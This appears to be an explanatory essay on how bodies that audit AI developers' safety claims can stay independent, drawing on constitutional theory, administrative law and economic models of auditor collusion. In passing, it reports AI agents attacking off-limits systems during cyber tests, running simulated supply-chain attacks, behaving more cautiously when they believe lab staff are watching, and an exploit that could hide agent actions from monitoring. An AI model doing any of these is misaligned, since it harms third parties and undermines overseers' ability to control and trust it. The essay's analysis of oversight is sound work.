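# Independence and separation of powers in bodies that audit AI developers' safety claims

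## What an audit of an AI safety claim is, and what can bias it

An audit of an AI safety claim is an outsider's examination of an AI developer's statement about the safety of its own work. The claim may concern a model ("it cannot break into a company network on its own"), a safeguard ("our filters stop people from using it to break in") or an internal practice ("no model goes out before it passes our tests"). The auditor tests the claim against evidence and reports a conclusion that others, such as customers, insurers and regulators, intend to rely on. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) split the work into verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures something, such as how often a model writes working attack code. They reserve the word "audit" for work based on deep access to a company's non-public information.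 In January 2026 they thought such audits did not yet exist for the most capable models, though they counted a few recent reviews as early attempts.

In late 2026, non-profits such as METR, Redwood Research and Transluce do much of the auditing. Governments also test models under voluntary agreements with developers, chiefly through the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Fewer commercial firms are involved. OpenAI named the security firm Pattern Labs among its outside testers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), but accounting and product-testing firms were still only candidates when Kahn interviewed Miles Brundage for *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). The question of who checks the developers became urgent in summer 2026. While taking cybersecurity tests, AI agents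 (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) attacked real systems that were off limits, as UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) recounts, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four "embedded assessors", organisations whose staff work inside the company for a time: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Many safety researchers thought the access fell far short of the promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

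### From the claim to a decision

An auditor can't test the claim "our safeguards stop this model from helping with cyberattacks" until someone has decided what it means. They must decide whether explaining a published software flaw counts as help, how skilled the attacker is, how many tries the attacker gets, and whether the claim still holds if one request in a thousand slips through. Making these decisions is called *setting the standard*, and developers have done much of it themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside tests as a supplement to the company's own testing under its Preparedness Framework, which is its policy on dangerous capabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI also published four areas and seven principles that it wanted outside assessors to follow, including time to fix findings before publication, according to Constantin (2026) in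 *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. OpenAI may have had no improper motive, since the field has no agreed standard for a rigorous audit, as Krywko pointed out the same month in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Even so, a developer that helps set the standard influences the result before the audit begins.

The next step is *gathering evidence*. Company staff write harmful requests, send them to the model and count how many get useful answers. These requests have to get past the model's training to refuse and the classifiers, which are separate programs that scan for dangerous activity and block it. Outsiders may then run their own tests or examine the company's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement to examine OpenAI's tests over six weeks.

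An audit's findings depend heavily on which version of the model the outside auditors get. In late 2026 AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and the model got through in all 12 attempts. AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards, and UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards engaged. According to a Turkish news report, TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, that the released one had stricter safeguards against higher-risk cyber help, and that these reduced the risk of misuse. AISI and OpenAI can both be right, because AISI measured what the model can do without safeguards and did not test the safeguards that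 OpenAI's claim was about. The result does make those safeguards more important, since anyone who gets past them now has a very capable tool.

*Judging the claim* means deciding whether the evidence is good enough. Suppose an outside team sends 300 attack requests to the safeguarded model and gets no help with any of them. If the safeguards failed on one request in 100, the team would still see no failures about one time in twenty (0.99 to the power 300 is 0.049). If they failed on one in 1,000, it would see no failures about three times in four. The test is therefore evidence against a failure rate of several per cent but almost no evidence against a rate of one in 1,000, and even this assumes that the 300 requests resemble what real attackers would send. Brundage and colleagues offer a sample conclusion for a short audit like this, in which the auditor found, in three weeks, "no evidence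 that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This is much weaker than "our safeguards stop this model", but the two could easily be confused in a press release.

*Imposing a consequence* means acting on the judgment. After the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take legacy systems offline and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. That advice asked the model's possible victims to act, while the decision to release the model had stayed with the developer. OpenAI released the earlier GPT-6 Astra about a month after pausing it on safety grounds, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported on September 4 in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. AISI had also tested that model before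 its public release, and found that it carried out supply-chain attacks (planting malicious code in software that other people install) in 29.2% of simulations, according to Constantin (2026), *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. OpenAI may have seen the finding privately before then, but AISI published it on September 28, more than three weeks after the model's public release.

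Two further jobs concern the overseer. One is *appointing and paying* it. OpenAI recruited its own four assessors, while the British government funds AISI. The other is *reviewing the overseer*, which, for AI auditors, is the least filled of the six jobs. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that inspects and can punish the auditors of listed companies. Without one, readers depend on an overseer's willingness to report its own mistakes.

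### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants have long distinguished two kinds of independence. An auditor is independent *in fact* if they would reach the same conclusion no matter who gained or lost by it. This is a state of mind, which outsiders cannot observe. An auditor is independent *in appearance* if a reasonable outsider who knew all the auditor's ties would see no reason to doubt their impartiality. Outsiders can check this kind because contracts, shareholdings and past employment leave records.

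An evaluator's actual independence can differ from how independent they appear. One who owns shares in the developer may still write a scrupulous report, and one with no visible tie may be hoping for a job there. Rules can only address visible ties. In discussing how much an audit firm may earn from one client, Brundage and colleagues use a test of appearance, calling revenue "material" once people could reasonably see it as a threat to independence. They would also bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose any they hold.

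Much of the argument over OpenAI's November programme is about appearance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the research teams and choose which staff they speak to. It was published the day after the announcement, when there were no new findings to dispute. The magazine disclosed that its parent company has sued OpenAI, which lets readers judge its own independence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi thought the four assessors credible but the terms weaker than Altman's pledge. Goodfire's role raises a different doubt. Its researchers will help debug OpenAI's training runs, and the "primary audience" for their work is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That work is useful but closer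 to consulting, and people who helped repair a system are badly placed to certify it afterwards.

Independence in fact keeps bias out of a finding. The appearance of independence also matters, mainly because readers can judge an auditor's independence only by how it appears, and an honest report that nobody believes will not change a decision.

### Bias and honest error

An audit can reach a wrong finding without being biased. In July 2025 CAISI looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Its experts found two vulnerabilities and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. They later combined the vulnerabilities with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). If CAISI had stopped at its first analysis, it would have passed on a false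 reassurance with no motive to do so. AISI made a mistake that could make the models look more dangerous than they were. It misconfigured Zero Energy, so the models began with more access to the simulated network than it had intended. AISI disclosed the error, and Mathur quoted the disclosure in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

Weak methods can bias an audit in one direction even when the auditors are honest. Testers who fail to elicit everything a model can do will always understate its abilities. Krywko described an experiment in which Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied who the model believed it was talking to. The model tended to answer more cautiously when it believed it was talking to employees of AI labs. The effects were small on average, but an auditor whom the model mistakes for a lab employee may see slightly better behaviour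 than the public does.

A better test for bias is to imagine a second team with the same access, time and tools and nothing to gain or lose. If that team would have written the same wrong report, the error came from access or method. Otherwise it came from bias. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below that of human researchers, as Mother Jones noted. Anyone in their place would have run the same risk of missing things, so changing who appointed them would not have helped, though a longer stay might have. More access does not solve every problem, however. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that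 auditors mainly need people to talk to.

The imagined second team leaves one awkward case, in which the company under audit decides how much an auditor may see. Limited access is then partly the choice of a party with a stake in the result, and that choice can bias the conclusion even when the auditor is unbiased.

### Money, access, careers and political pressure

Money is the most familiar of the four routes by which bias enters an audit. Under an *auditee-pays* model, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Brundage and colleagues write that payment should not depend on the result, but that this is not enough, because an auditor may still expect future work to depend on pleasing the client. They cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings, since auditors passed both companies' accounts before they collapsed. In other fields, concern begins when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's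 annual fees. Frontier AI has very few clients, and a firm whose only work was auditing seven developers for equal fees would get about 14% of its income from each.

An auditor that takes no fee avoids that problem but still depends on developers for access. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it free access to their models, and a group that studies unreleased models has little to study if developers stop inviting it. Controlling access also gives developers influence over what the public learns. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant". None of this proves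 that METR has softened its findings. After a pilot at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood publicly reported an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. But OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received only a broad summary, so outsiders cannot tell how much the summary left out.

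Career prospects can also bias auditors, though more slowly. Few people have the skills to audit a frontier developer, and Kahn reported that those who do often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. An auditor who hopes for such an offer has a reason to please the company, and one who has just left a developer may still have shares and friends there. People inside a developer risk losing the job they already have. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that OpenAI's latest firings exposed the danger of self-policing. Chiodo described embedded auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". *Capture* means that an overseer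 serves the interests of those it oversees. It can result from bribes or from years of friendly contact, and a captured overseer may sincerely believe that its judgement has not changed.

Political pressure bears most directly on government testers such as AISI, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It can bias findings either way, since a minister might prefer a mild report when courting AI investment or an alarming one when preparing new rules. TRT Haber reported that the Prime Minister had the Zero Energy findings before he declared on a Monday that it was time to draw a clear line to keep AI under human control. AISI published the findings the next day. Governments routinely brief their leaders before publication, and nothing suggests that anyone altered a result. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly so that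 no single institution controls oversight of AI, but a private auditor again needs a client.

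## Theory: why investigating, judging and punishing are given to different bodies

One body could do all six jobs in an audit system, from writing the standard to reviewing its own work, with less time and money than six bodies would need. The reasons for dividing the jobs come mostly from writers on constitutions, who wanted to protect citizens from kings and senates. A developer needs similar protection from a careless or hostile auditor. But the public also needs protection from a dangerous model that an auditor wrongly passes, and the constitutional arguments help much less with that.

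### Montesquieu's claim and Locke's reason

The best-known version of this argument is in Book XI of Montesquieu's *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He divided government into making laws, carrying out public decisions, and judging crimes and disputes. He thought anyone with power pushes it as far as it will go, so other powers must check it. A legislature that also judged could make up the law for each case, and an executive that also judged could oppress the people it judged. He complained that in most ancient republics the people were both accuser and judge, which is the same fault as an investigator deciding the case he investigated.

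Montesquieu thought separate offices were not enough if the same group filled them all. Venice had different bodies to make laws, carry them out and judge, but nobles filled each one, which he thought left "almost one and the same power". Three AI audit bodies full of former colleagues from one developer would have the same weakness, regardless of their charters.

Montesquieu gave surprisingly few reasons for separating these powers. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2013), in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, thinks most of them are tautologies. Montesquieu wrote, for example, that power over citizens would be arbitrary if judges could also legislate, because the judge would then be the legislator. This repeats the claim without explaining why the power would be arbitrary.

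Waldron finds a better reason in the English philosopher John Locke. People who make general laws must live under them, so they have a motive to keep the laws bearable. They lose that motive if they can also decide whom to prosecute and convict, because they can then spare themselves. Waldron admits that this argument can fail, since a fanatic may accept the burden of his own law and a law in general terms can still single out a particular group. The second weakness is serious in AI because there are so few frontier developers that a general rule about very large models might apply to only one company, known to everyone drafting the rule.

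Locke's argument has a further limit when the rule is a safety standard. His lawmakers have a motive to avoid harsh rules. A developer that helps to write a safety standard has the same motive, but the danger in this case is a lax rule, which mostly harms outsiders. Locke's argument is therefore a good reason not to let developers judge their own compliance, but it does not justify trusting them with the standard.

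Waldron himself argues for what he calls *articulated governance*, in which a legislature should make a general rule and a court should hear whether someone broke it before officials act against that person. His example is Voltaire, who was beaten up by a nobleman's servants and sent to the Bastille after he complained. Even if Voltaire had deserved a beating, Waldron writes, there should first have been a law, a hearing and time to appeal. These steps let people learn the rule, plan with it in mind and answer the accusation.

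For an AI developer, this would mean that the threshold is published before the test and that the developer can reply before the verdict. A reply can also make the verdict more accurate. For example, OpenAI pointed out that UK AISI had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the released safeguards, which a judge would need to know before deciding whether those safeguards work.

### Three principles under one name

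"Separation of powers" often covers three ideas that Waldron distinguishes. *Separating functions* means that different people make rules, judge cases and carry out decisions. *Dispersing power* means that nobody holds too much power of any kind. *Mutual checking* means that one body needs another's agreement to act or can block the other's actions. Most safeguards in an audit system serve mainly one of these aims, and none is enough on its own.

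| Safeguard | Principle it mainly serves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One body publishes the standard before another tests the model | Separating functions | The standard may be too weak |
| Investigators do not decide whether the model failed | Separating functions | The judge may see only what they chose to collect |
| Several auditors can examine the same developer | Dispersing power | Each may still investigate and judge |
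| Staff can report concerns to more than one overseer | Dispersing power | Every overseer may assume that another will act |
| A second body must confirm a long halt to a release | Mutual checking | Both may rely on the same faulty test |
| An "auditor of auditors" can inspect and punish them | Mutual checking | It may depend on the same developers or politicians |

The distinction between dispersing power and separating functions helps tell apart proposals that sound alike. A government that licensed five competing auditors would disperse power, but if each auditor wrote its own standard and judged its own tests, the government would not have separated any functions.

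Career independence is not in the table because all three principles depend on it. James Madison explained why in *The Federalist 51*, a 1788 newspaper essay defending the draft American constitution. Each department needs "a will of its own", he wrote, so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. They should also have as little say as possible over the others' pay, because he thought that without independent pay any other independence would be "merely nominal". OpenAI's assessment programme, in which the company recruited its own assessors, falls well short of this standard.

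Madison wanted officials to have both the legal means to defend their office and a personal motive to do so, because he did not expect them to resist pressure out of virtue. Ambition, he wrote, must "counteract ambition". An auditor with a right to publish has the means, but its motive depends on whether publishing could lose it the next contract.

### Separation inside one agency

An agency can assign these functions to different staff without splitting into two agencies. The main American rule is section 554(d) of the 1946 *Administrative Procedure Act*, which covers cases that a statute requires an agency to decide on the record after a hearing. The official who hears the evidence also writes the initial decision. That official may not discuss disputed facts with one side alone or work under anyone who investigates or prosecutes for the agency. An employee who investigates or prosecutes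 a case may not help decide that case or a factually related one, except as a witness or lawyer in public proceedings. In *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*, a federal court described the rule as an attempt to limit the unfairness of letting one commission investigate, charge and decide.

The deportation case *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath* (1950) shows the fault Congress wanted to correct. Immigration officials arrested Wong, a Chinese citizen and ship's crew member, for overstaying his shore leave. The inspector who presided at his hearing had not investigated him, but inspectors did both jobs, so an inspector who judged a colleague's investigation might later have that colleague judge one of his own. No prosecutor took part, so the presiding inspector also had to question Wong, cross-examine any witnesses for him and present the evidence against him. The inspector then recommended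 deportation.

The government admitted that the hearing broke the Act's rules and argued only that the Act did not cover deportation. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and ordered Wong's release without requiring him to show that his inspector was biased. Justice Robert Jackson quoted a Labor Department committee that thought an impartial hearing "psychologically improbable" when the same officer must both make the case as strong as possible and weigh it. An Attorney General's committee had reasoned that investigating or arguing a case changes how people see it, and that an agency could solve much of the problem by keeping those people away from the decision.

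The Labor Department committee also warned that using different inspectors for each case was not enough, because people who swap roles within one service tend to see things the same way. The warning applies to a small profession such as AI auditing. If two AI audit groups took turns reviewing each other, each would have a reason to be lenient.

Wong won because Congress had passed a statute, but the American constitution does not always require the same separation. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held that combining investigation and judgment does not violate due process "without more". A Wisconsin board of practising physicians had investigated Duane Larkin, a doctor, and then told him that it would hold its own hearing on whether to suspend his licence, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Withrow v. Larkin*. A lower court stopped the hearing, but the Supreme Court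 reversed 9–0. A person who challenges such a combination must show that the risk of bias or prejudgment is intolerably high in their particular case, according to LexPlug's *Withrow v. Larkin Case Brief*.

Redish and McCall (2018), in *Due Process Free Expression and the Administrative State*, call the reasoning in *Withrow* embarrassingly poor and object that the decision lets agencies do what would be unconstitutional in a court. *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* treats *Withrow* as still the accepted view, but says that *Williams v. Pennsylvania*, a 2016 ruling on the disqualification of a judge, raises a substantial question about it.

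*Withrow* is of limited use in designing an audit system. The Court decided what the constitution forbids, and a lawful arrangement can still produce findings that few people should rely on. Its test also requires proof about a particular case, which is hard to give when nobody can observe an auditor's state of mind. This is a good reason to separate investigating from judging in advance. *Withrow* does count against the stronger claim that a body that does both must be unfair, and a medical board shows why someone might accept the combination, since doctors are best able to judge medical work.

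Section 554 has exceptions that are awkward for AI. Its separation rule does not apply to decisions on *initial* licences or to the heads of the agency, and none of the section applies when a decision rests "solely on inspections, tests, or elections". If Congress required developers to get a licence before releasing a new model, the agency could therefore test the model and decide on the first licence without this separation. The exemption for tests makes sense when the result is hard to dispute, as when an inspector weighs a loaf of bread, but the result of a model test can be disputed on many grounds, including the choice of requests and the version of the model.

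### One body with four jobs

A hypothetical Model Safety Office has the power to write standards, test models, judge them and keep the fines. Under its standard, a model may help with cyberattacks only "rarely". Its staff send a new model 1,000 attack requests and count 6 useful answers. The Office then decides that "rarely" means no more than 5 in 1,000, fails the model and adds a £10 million fine to its own budget.

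Parliament could begin by sending the fine to the Treasury. The Office would then no longer gain financially from a finding of failure, as judges do when they live off the fines they impose. Its staff would still have reasons to want a failure, because they have spent weeks on the case and want the Office to look effective. The change could even bias the Office toward passing models, if failing one means paying for a long court battle and getting nothing back.

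Next, a separate body writes the standard and publishes the limit of 5 in 1,000 before the test. The Office can no longer set the limit just below the score it has found, but it still decides which answers count as useful. If two of the six answers only repeated advice from a public website, the Office could leave them out, and the model would pass with 4.

An independent panel can make that decision without the testers' attachment to their own case. The panel hears the developer, discounts the two answers and passes the model. But it still depends on the evidence the testers collected and, more seriously, may hear only the cases they bring. If the Office had sent 1,000 clumsy requests and received no help, it would have reported a pass, the developer would not have appealed, and no panel would have reviewed the result. A separate judge therefore protects developers from unfair failures much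 more than it protects the public from undeserved passes. Even if the panel also reviewed passes, it would have no evidence about requests the testers hadn't thought to send.

The Office now only tests, so giving the testing to another body would transfer its weaknesses too. A second tester who repeats part of the work is more useful, provided the two make different mistakes. If each has a 30% chance of missing a flaw and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 9% of the time. If they use the same tools and learned the same techniques, that figure could be close to 30%.

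Chance can also produce a wrong result, however the jobs are assigned. A model that truly helps with 4 requests in 1,000 meets the standard, but it would give 6 or more useful answers in about one in five tests of 1,000 requests. A model that truly helps with 8 in 1,000 breaks the standard, but it would give 5 or fewer in about one in five. Sending more requests reduces these errors.

Economists have turned parts of this example into formal models of divided regulators. In the example, who takes over each job matters more than the order of the changes. If the developer had written the standard and paid the panel, the jobs would have been divided but the result would have been worse than before.

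### Delay, blame and scarce experts

The most obvious objection to separating these functions is delay. UK AISI published its finding about GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks only after OpenAI had released the model, even though no separate panel was involved. Waldron would accept some delay because he wants power to go through orderly steps, but he is thinking of a person waiting for a punishment. When a model is already in use, the public bears the risk of waiting.

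Montesquieu gave executive power to one person because it needs quick action. He thought liberty would end if the executive were free to imprison people who could offer security for their good behaviour, but he let the legislature authorise it to imprison suspects for a short, limited time in an emergency. Similarly, one body could have the power to stop a model's release for a few days, and another could decide whether the halt continues. Separation can also make investigators quicker. In *Hannah v. Larche*, the Supreme Court upheld a civil rights commission's procedures because the commission only found facts and did not decide anyone's case.

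The objection about cost is harder to answer. In Wong's case, the government complained of inconvenience and expense. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that there would naturally be some, but that Congress had decided fairness was worth it. Two years later, Congress overrode the ruling for immigration cases, according to LexPlug's *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath*.

Division can also leave nobody responsible. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes, whom Waldron quotes, exaggerated when he predicted that "nothing would be done" if one person judged and another carried out the judgment, since courts and police divide the work this way. But a tester may correctly measure a model without safeguards while the developer tests the safeguards and a panel applies the standard as written. If the model then causes harm, all of them can say that they did their jobs. Someone therefore has to be responsible for asking whether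 the combined findings are enough to judge the model that people will use.

In AI, the strongest objection to separating these functions is the shortage of experts. The legal scholar Kavanagh notes that some writers see the whole purpose of separation as efficiency, meaning that each task goes to the body best suited to it. On that view, it makes no sense to have people judge evidence they cannot understand. Madison accepted for the same reason that another department might choose the judges, because judges need special qualifications and the method of choosing them should put skill first. His second reason was that permanent tenure would soon destroy any feeling of dependence on whoever had appointed them. AI assessors have the special qualifications but not the permanent tenure; Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, for example, covered six weeks.

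A small audit group can still separate functions internally by having some staff run the tests and others, who took no part in them, write the conclusion. Even one person can separate functions to some extent by performing them in sequence. During the Troubles in Northern Ireland, judges in the juryless Diplock courts gave themselves formal legal directions, then made findings of fact, and only then passed sentence. Waldron thinks this is better than blurring the roles, but not enough by itself. An easy way for AI auditors to apply similar discipline would be to write down the pass mark and scoring rules before seeing the results.

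### Madison's case for partial sharing

In *Federalist, no. 47*, Madison answered critics who said that the draft constitution mixed the powers too much. He agreed that putting all powers in the same hands was "the very definition of tyranny", but denied that Montesquieu had wanted total separation. Montesquieu's model was Britain, where the king appointed the judges and could veto laws. Madison concluded that the danger came only when whoever held the *whole* power of one department also held the whole power of another. He also found that none of the American states kept the departments completely apart, even those whose constitutions required it.

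In his next essay, which Ballotpedia's *Federalist No. 48 by James Madison (1788)* reprints, Madison argued that the departments will not stay separate in practice unless they are "connected and blended" enough for each to have some control over the others. He called written boundaries alone "parchment barriers", a phrase that the University of Louisville's *On the Separation of Powers and Checks and Balances* explains. In an audit system, his argument supports letting a judging panel order more tests or letting an auditor of auditors reopen a finding, both of which total separation would forbid.

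The reply is convincing about overseers who share power with one another, but much weaker about overseers who share it with the company under audit. Madison's departments were all public bodies with some power over each other, whereas an assessor whose staff OpenAI can reject has no matching power over OpenAI's staff. It is reasonable to let a developer correct facts in a draft, because others can check the corrections, but a developer that chooses its examiners gains influence that outsiders can't easily measure. Madison's "whole power" test would miss this influence, since the developer never takes over the entire job of judging, so his later advice about appointments and pay is the better guide.

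Madison also assumed that officials would feel loyal to their own department. The legal scholars Levinson and Pildes dispute this in "Separation of Parties, Not Powers", an article described in NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*. They say that the truth about ambition checking ambition is "closer to the opposite". A legislator and a president from the same party may help each other instead of defending their institutions. AI auditors have no parties in this sense, but sharing funders or friends, or hoping for jobs at the same company, could have a similar effect.

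### Independence and accountability

If nobody can influence an overseer, nobody can correct it either. Madison raised a version of this problem when discussing how to protect a minority from an unjust majority. One method was to set up an authority independent of society, such as a hereditary ruler. He called this "a precarious security", because the authority might side with the majority or turn against everyone. A non-profit that tests software lacks a ruler's powers, but Madison's reasoning applies more closely as an auditor gains the power to halt a model. Such an auditor could be too cautious, too friendly to one developer or bad at its work, and complete independence would shield it from correction in each case.

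Montesquieu offered a partial solution. He would not let the legislature stop the executive from acting, but he gave it the right to examine afterwards how officials had carried out the laws. He contrasted this with Crete and Sparta, where magistrates never had to account for what they did. A legislature could likewise question an AI overseer about its methods, spending and mistakes after it issues a finding. The legislature would have no power to change the finding, or to see it early enough to ask for a different one.

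Someone must be able to dismiss an incompetent auditor, because questioning one may not be enough. But whoever has that power can call an unwelcome finding incompetent. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 dealt with this by limiting what an agency could do to the examiners who heard its cases. According to the text the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in Wong's case, examiners took cases in rotation where practicable, and a separate Civil Service Commission set their pay without regard to the agency's recommendations. The agency could remove an examiner only for good cause, which the Commission had to establish after a hearing. An examiner could still lose the job for bad work, but the Commission decided whether the work was bad.

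## Economic models: when an auditor gains by misreporting

An auditor who is safe from unfair dismissal may still want more work from the company under audit. Economists treat this as a choice. The auditor knows what the tests found, and compares the gain from reporting something milder with the loss if someone discovers the change. In a simple version, softening a finding pays when

*r* × *V* > *q* × *s* × *D*

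Here *r* is how much softening raises the chance that the company will rehire the auditor, and *V* is the value of that future work. The chance of a *back-check*, in which someone independent repeats part of the audit, is *q*. The chance that a back-check exposes the distortion is *s*, and *D* is what the auditor loses if exposed.

In a hypothetical case, softening raises the chance of rehiring by 40 percentage points, the future work is worth $2 million, one audit in five is back-checked, and a back-check exposes a distortion 80% of the time. The auditor's expected gain from softening is 0.4 × $2 million = $800,000, and its risk of exposure is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. Softening is therefore profitable unless *D* exceeds $800,000 / 0.16 = $5 million, and a small non-profit may not have that much to lose.

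The value of *r* can also be negative. A developer that wants to fix flaws before attackers find them may prefer to rehire the auditor who finds the most, and Brundage and colleagues cite problems that UK AISI and CAISI found before release and developers then fixed. But developers probably welcome such findings most when they stay private. If a finding would delay a release or appear in a newspaper, a mild version of it becomes more attractive to the developer. For an auditor that charges no fee, *V* is the value of future access.

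### What each safeguard changes

In the table, an auditor who hopes for a job at the company believes that softening raises the chance of an offer by 10 percentage points, and that the job would be worth an extra $3 million. This adds $300,000 to the gain.

| Arrangement | Gain from softening | Risk of exposure | Loss needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company chooses its auditor | $0.8 million | 16% | $5 million |
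| Another body assigns auditors at random | None | 16% | None |
| The company chooses, but half of audits get a back-check | $0.8 million | 40% | $2 million |
| The company chooses, and the auditor hopes for a job there | $1.1 million | 16% | $6.9 million |
| Random assignment, and the auditor hopes for a job there | $0.3 million | 16% | $1.9 million |

Random assignment sets *r* to zero because the company no longer chooses its next auditor. The same auditor may well return, but softening the report doesn't make that more likely. The auditor could still soften the report in the hope of a later job at the company, so random assignment and limits on later employment are not substitutes.

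Revoking an auditor's licence raises *D* by at most the value of the licence. If an auditor has $2 million to lose in total, the risk of exposure must be above 40% to deter misreporting, which at these figures requires back-checks on more than half of all audits.

More checking can deter less than expected if exposure has mild consequences. In an experiment in Indonesia, the economist Ben Olken told some villages that government auditors would certainly examine their road projects, when the usual chance was 4%. Olken's *Corruption Lecture* reports that about 20% of the spending on roads and related works was missing in those villages, against 29% in the others. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but most of it was faulty paperwork, which is hard to punish as theft. Back-checks on auditors would have the same problem, because even when *q* reaches 1, it deters little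 if *s* × *D* stays small.

### Pay that is worth keeping

One way to raise *D* is to pay overseers so well that they fear losing the job. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, developed this idea for police officers and other enforcers who might take bribes. As Olken sets out their model, an enforcer earns a wage *w* and could earn *v* elsewhere. Someone who takes a bribe *b* is caught with probability *p* and then earns only *v*. Otherwise the enforcer keeps both the wage and the bribe. Honesty and bribery are equally attractive when

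*w* = *p* × *v* + (1 − *p*) × (*w* + *b*)

which gives a pay premium, *w* − *v*, of *b* × (1 − *p*) / *p*. With a bribe of $0.8 million and a 16% risk of exposure, the premium is $4.2 million. A caught enforcer in this model also forfeits the bribe, so the total loss is $5 million, the same as before.

Because the premium makes the job very lucrative, Becker and Stigler suggested selling the job for the amount of the premium, so that an honest enforcer earns only the market wage overall. But an employer who can resell the job has a reason to fire people without cause. An AI auditor could post a bond instead of buying the job, but whoever decides that the auditor has misbehaved should not keep a forfeited bond.

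High pay also works only with some checking, because the required premium grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Olken describes a test of this by Di Tella and Schargrodsky, who studied the prices Buenos Aires hospitals paid for identical supplies during a crackdown on corruption. Prices fell by 14.6% in the first nine months, when monitoring was most intense, and purchasing officers' pay made no clear difference then. Once monitoring eased, better-paid officers paid lower prices. High pay seems most useful when officials expect some checks but not constant ones.

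### Where the bribe comes from

Becker and Stigler took the size of the bribe as given, but Jean Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, asked how much the supervised person would be willing to pay. His model has a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent. The agent knows whether the conditions make the work easy or hard, and wants to pass off easy work as hard. The supervisor sometimes gets proof of the conditions and sometimes learns nothing. The principal cannot tell whether a supervisor who reports nothing has learned nothing or is hiding proof.

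The agent will pay the supervisor to withhold the proof, up to the amount he would lose if it were revealed. The principal must therefore reward the supervisor at least that much for revealing it. An incorruptible supervisor would cost less, but Tirole found that the principal still does better with a corruptible supervisor than with none. If a delay would cost a developer $20 million, the developer could offer an auditor up to $20 million in future contracts for a mild finding, which a modest bonus for honesty would not match.

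Tirole assumed that the supervisor's evidence was "hard", which *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information* (1999) explains as roughly verifiable but possible to hide. A tamper-proof log of a successful attack is hard evidence. An assessor's impression that the safety team takes warnings seriously is soft, and a dishonest assessor could make it up. Kessler (2004), in *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships*, found that the frequency of audits doesn't matter if a colluding auditor can hide evidence but not forge it. If the auditor can falsify evidence, the principal benefits from more frequent and more accurate audits. This is a good reason to make test logs hard to forge before paying for more audits.

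*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds to Tirole's model the possibility that a company pays the supervisor not to look. In their model, the principal can ignore this problem if looking costs little and is likely to produce information. AI auditing probably doesn't meet that condition, because audits of frontier models are expensive and may find nothing. Back-checks are also weak against this kind of collusion, because an auditor who made little effort can truthfully write "we found no failures." If a back-check exposes lack of effort only 10% of the time, the loss needed to deter the auditor in the first example rises from $5 million to $40 million.

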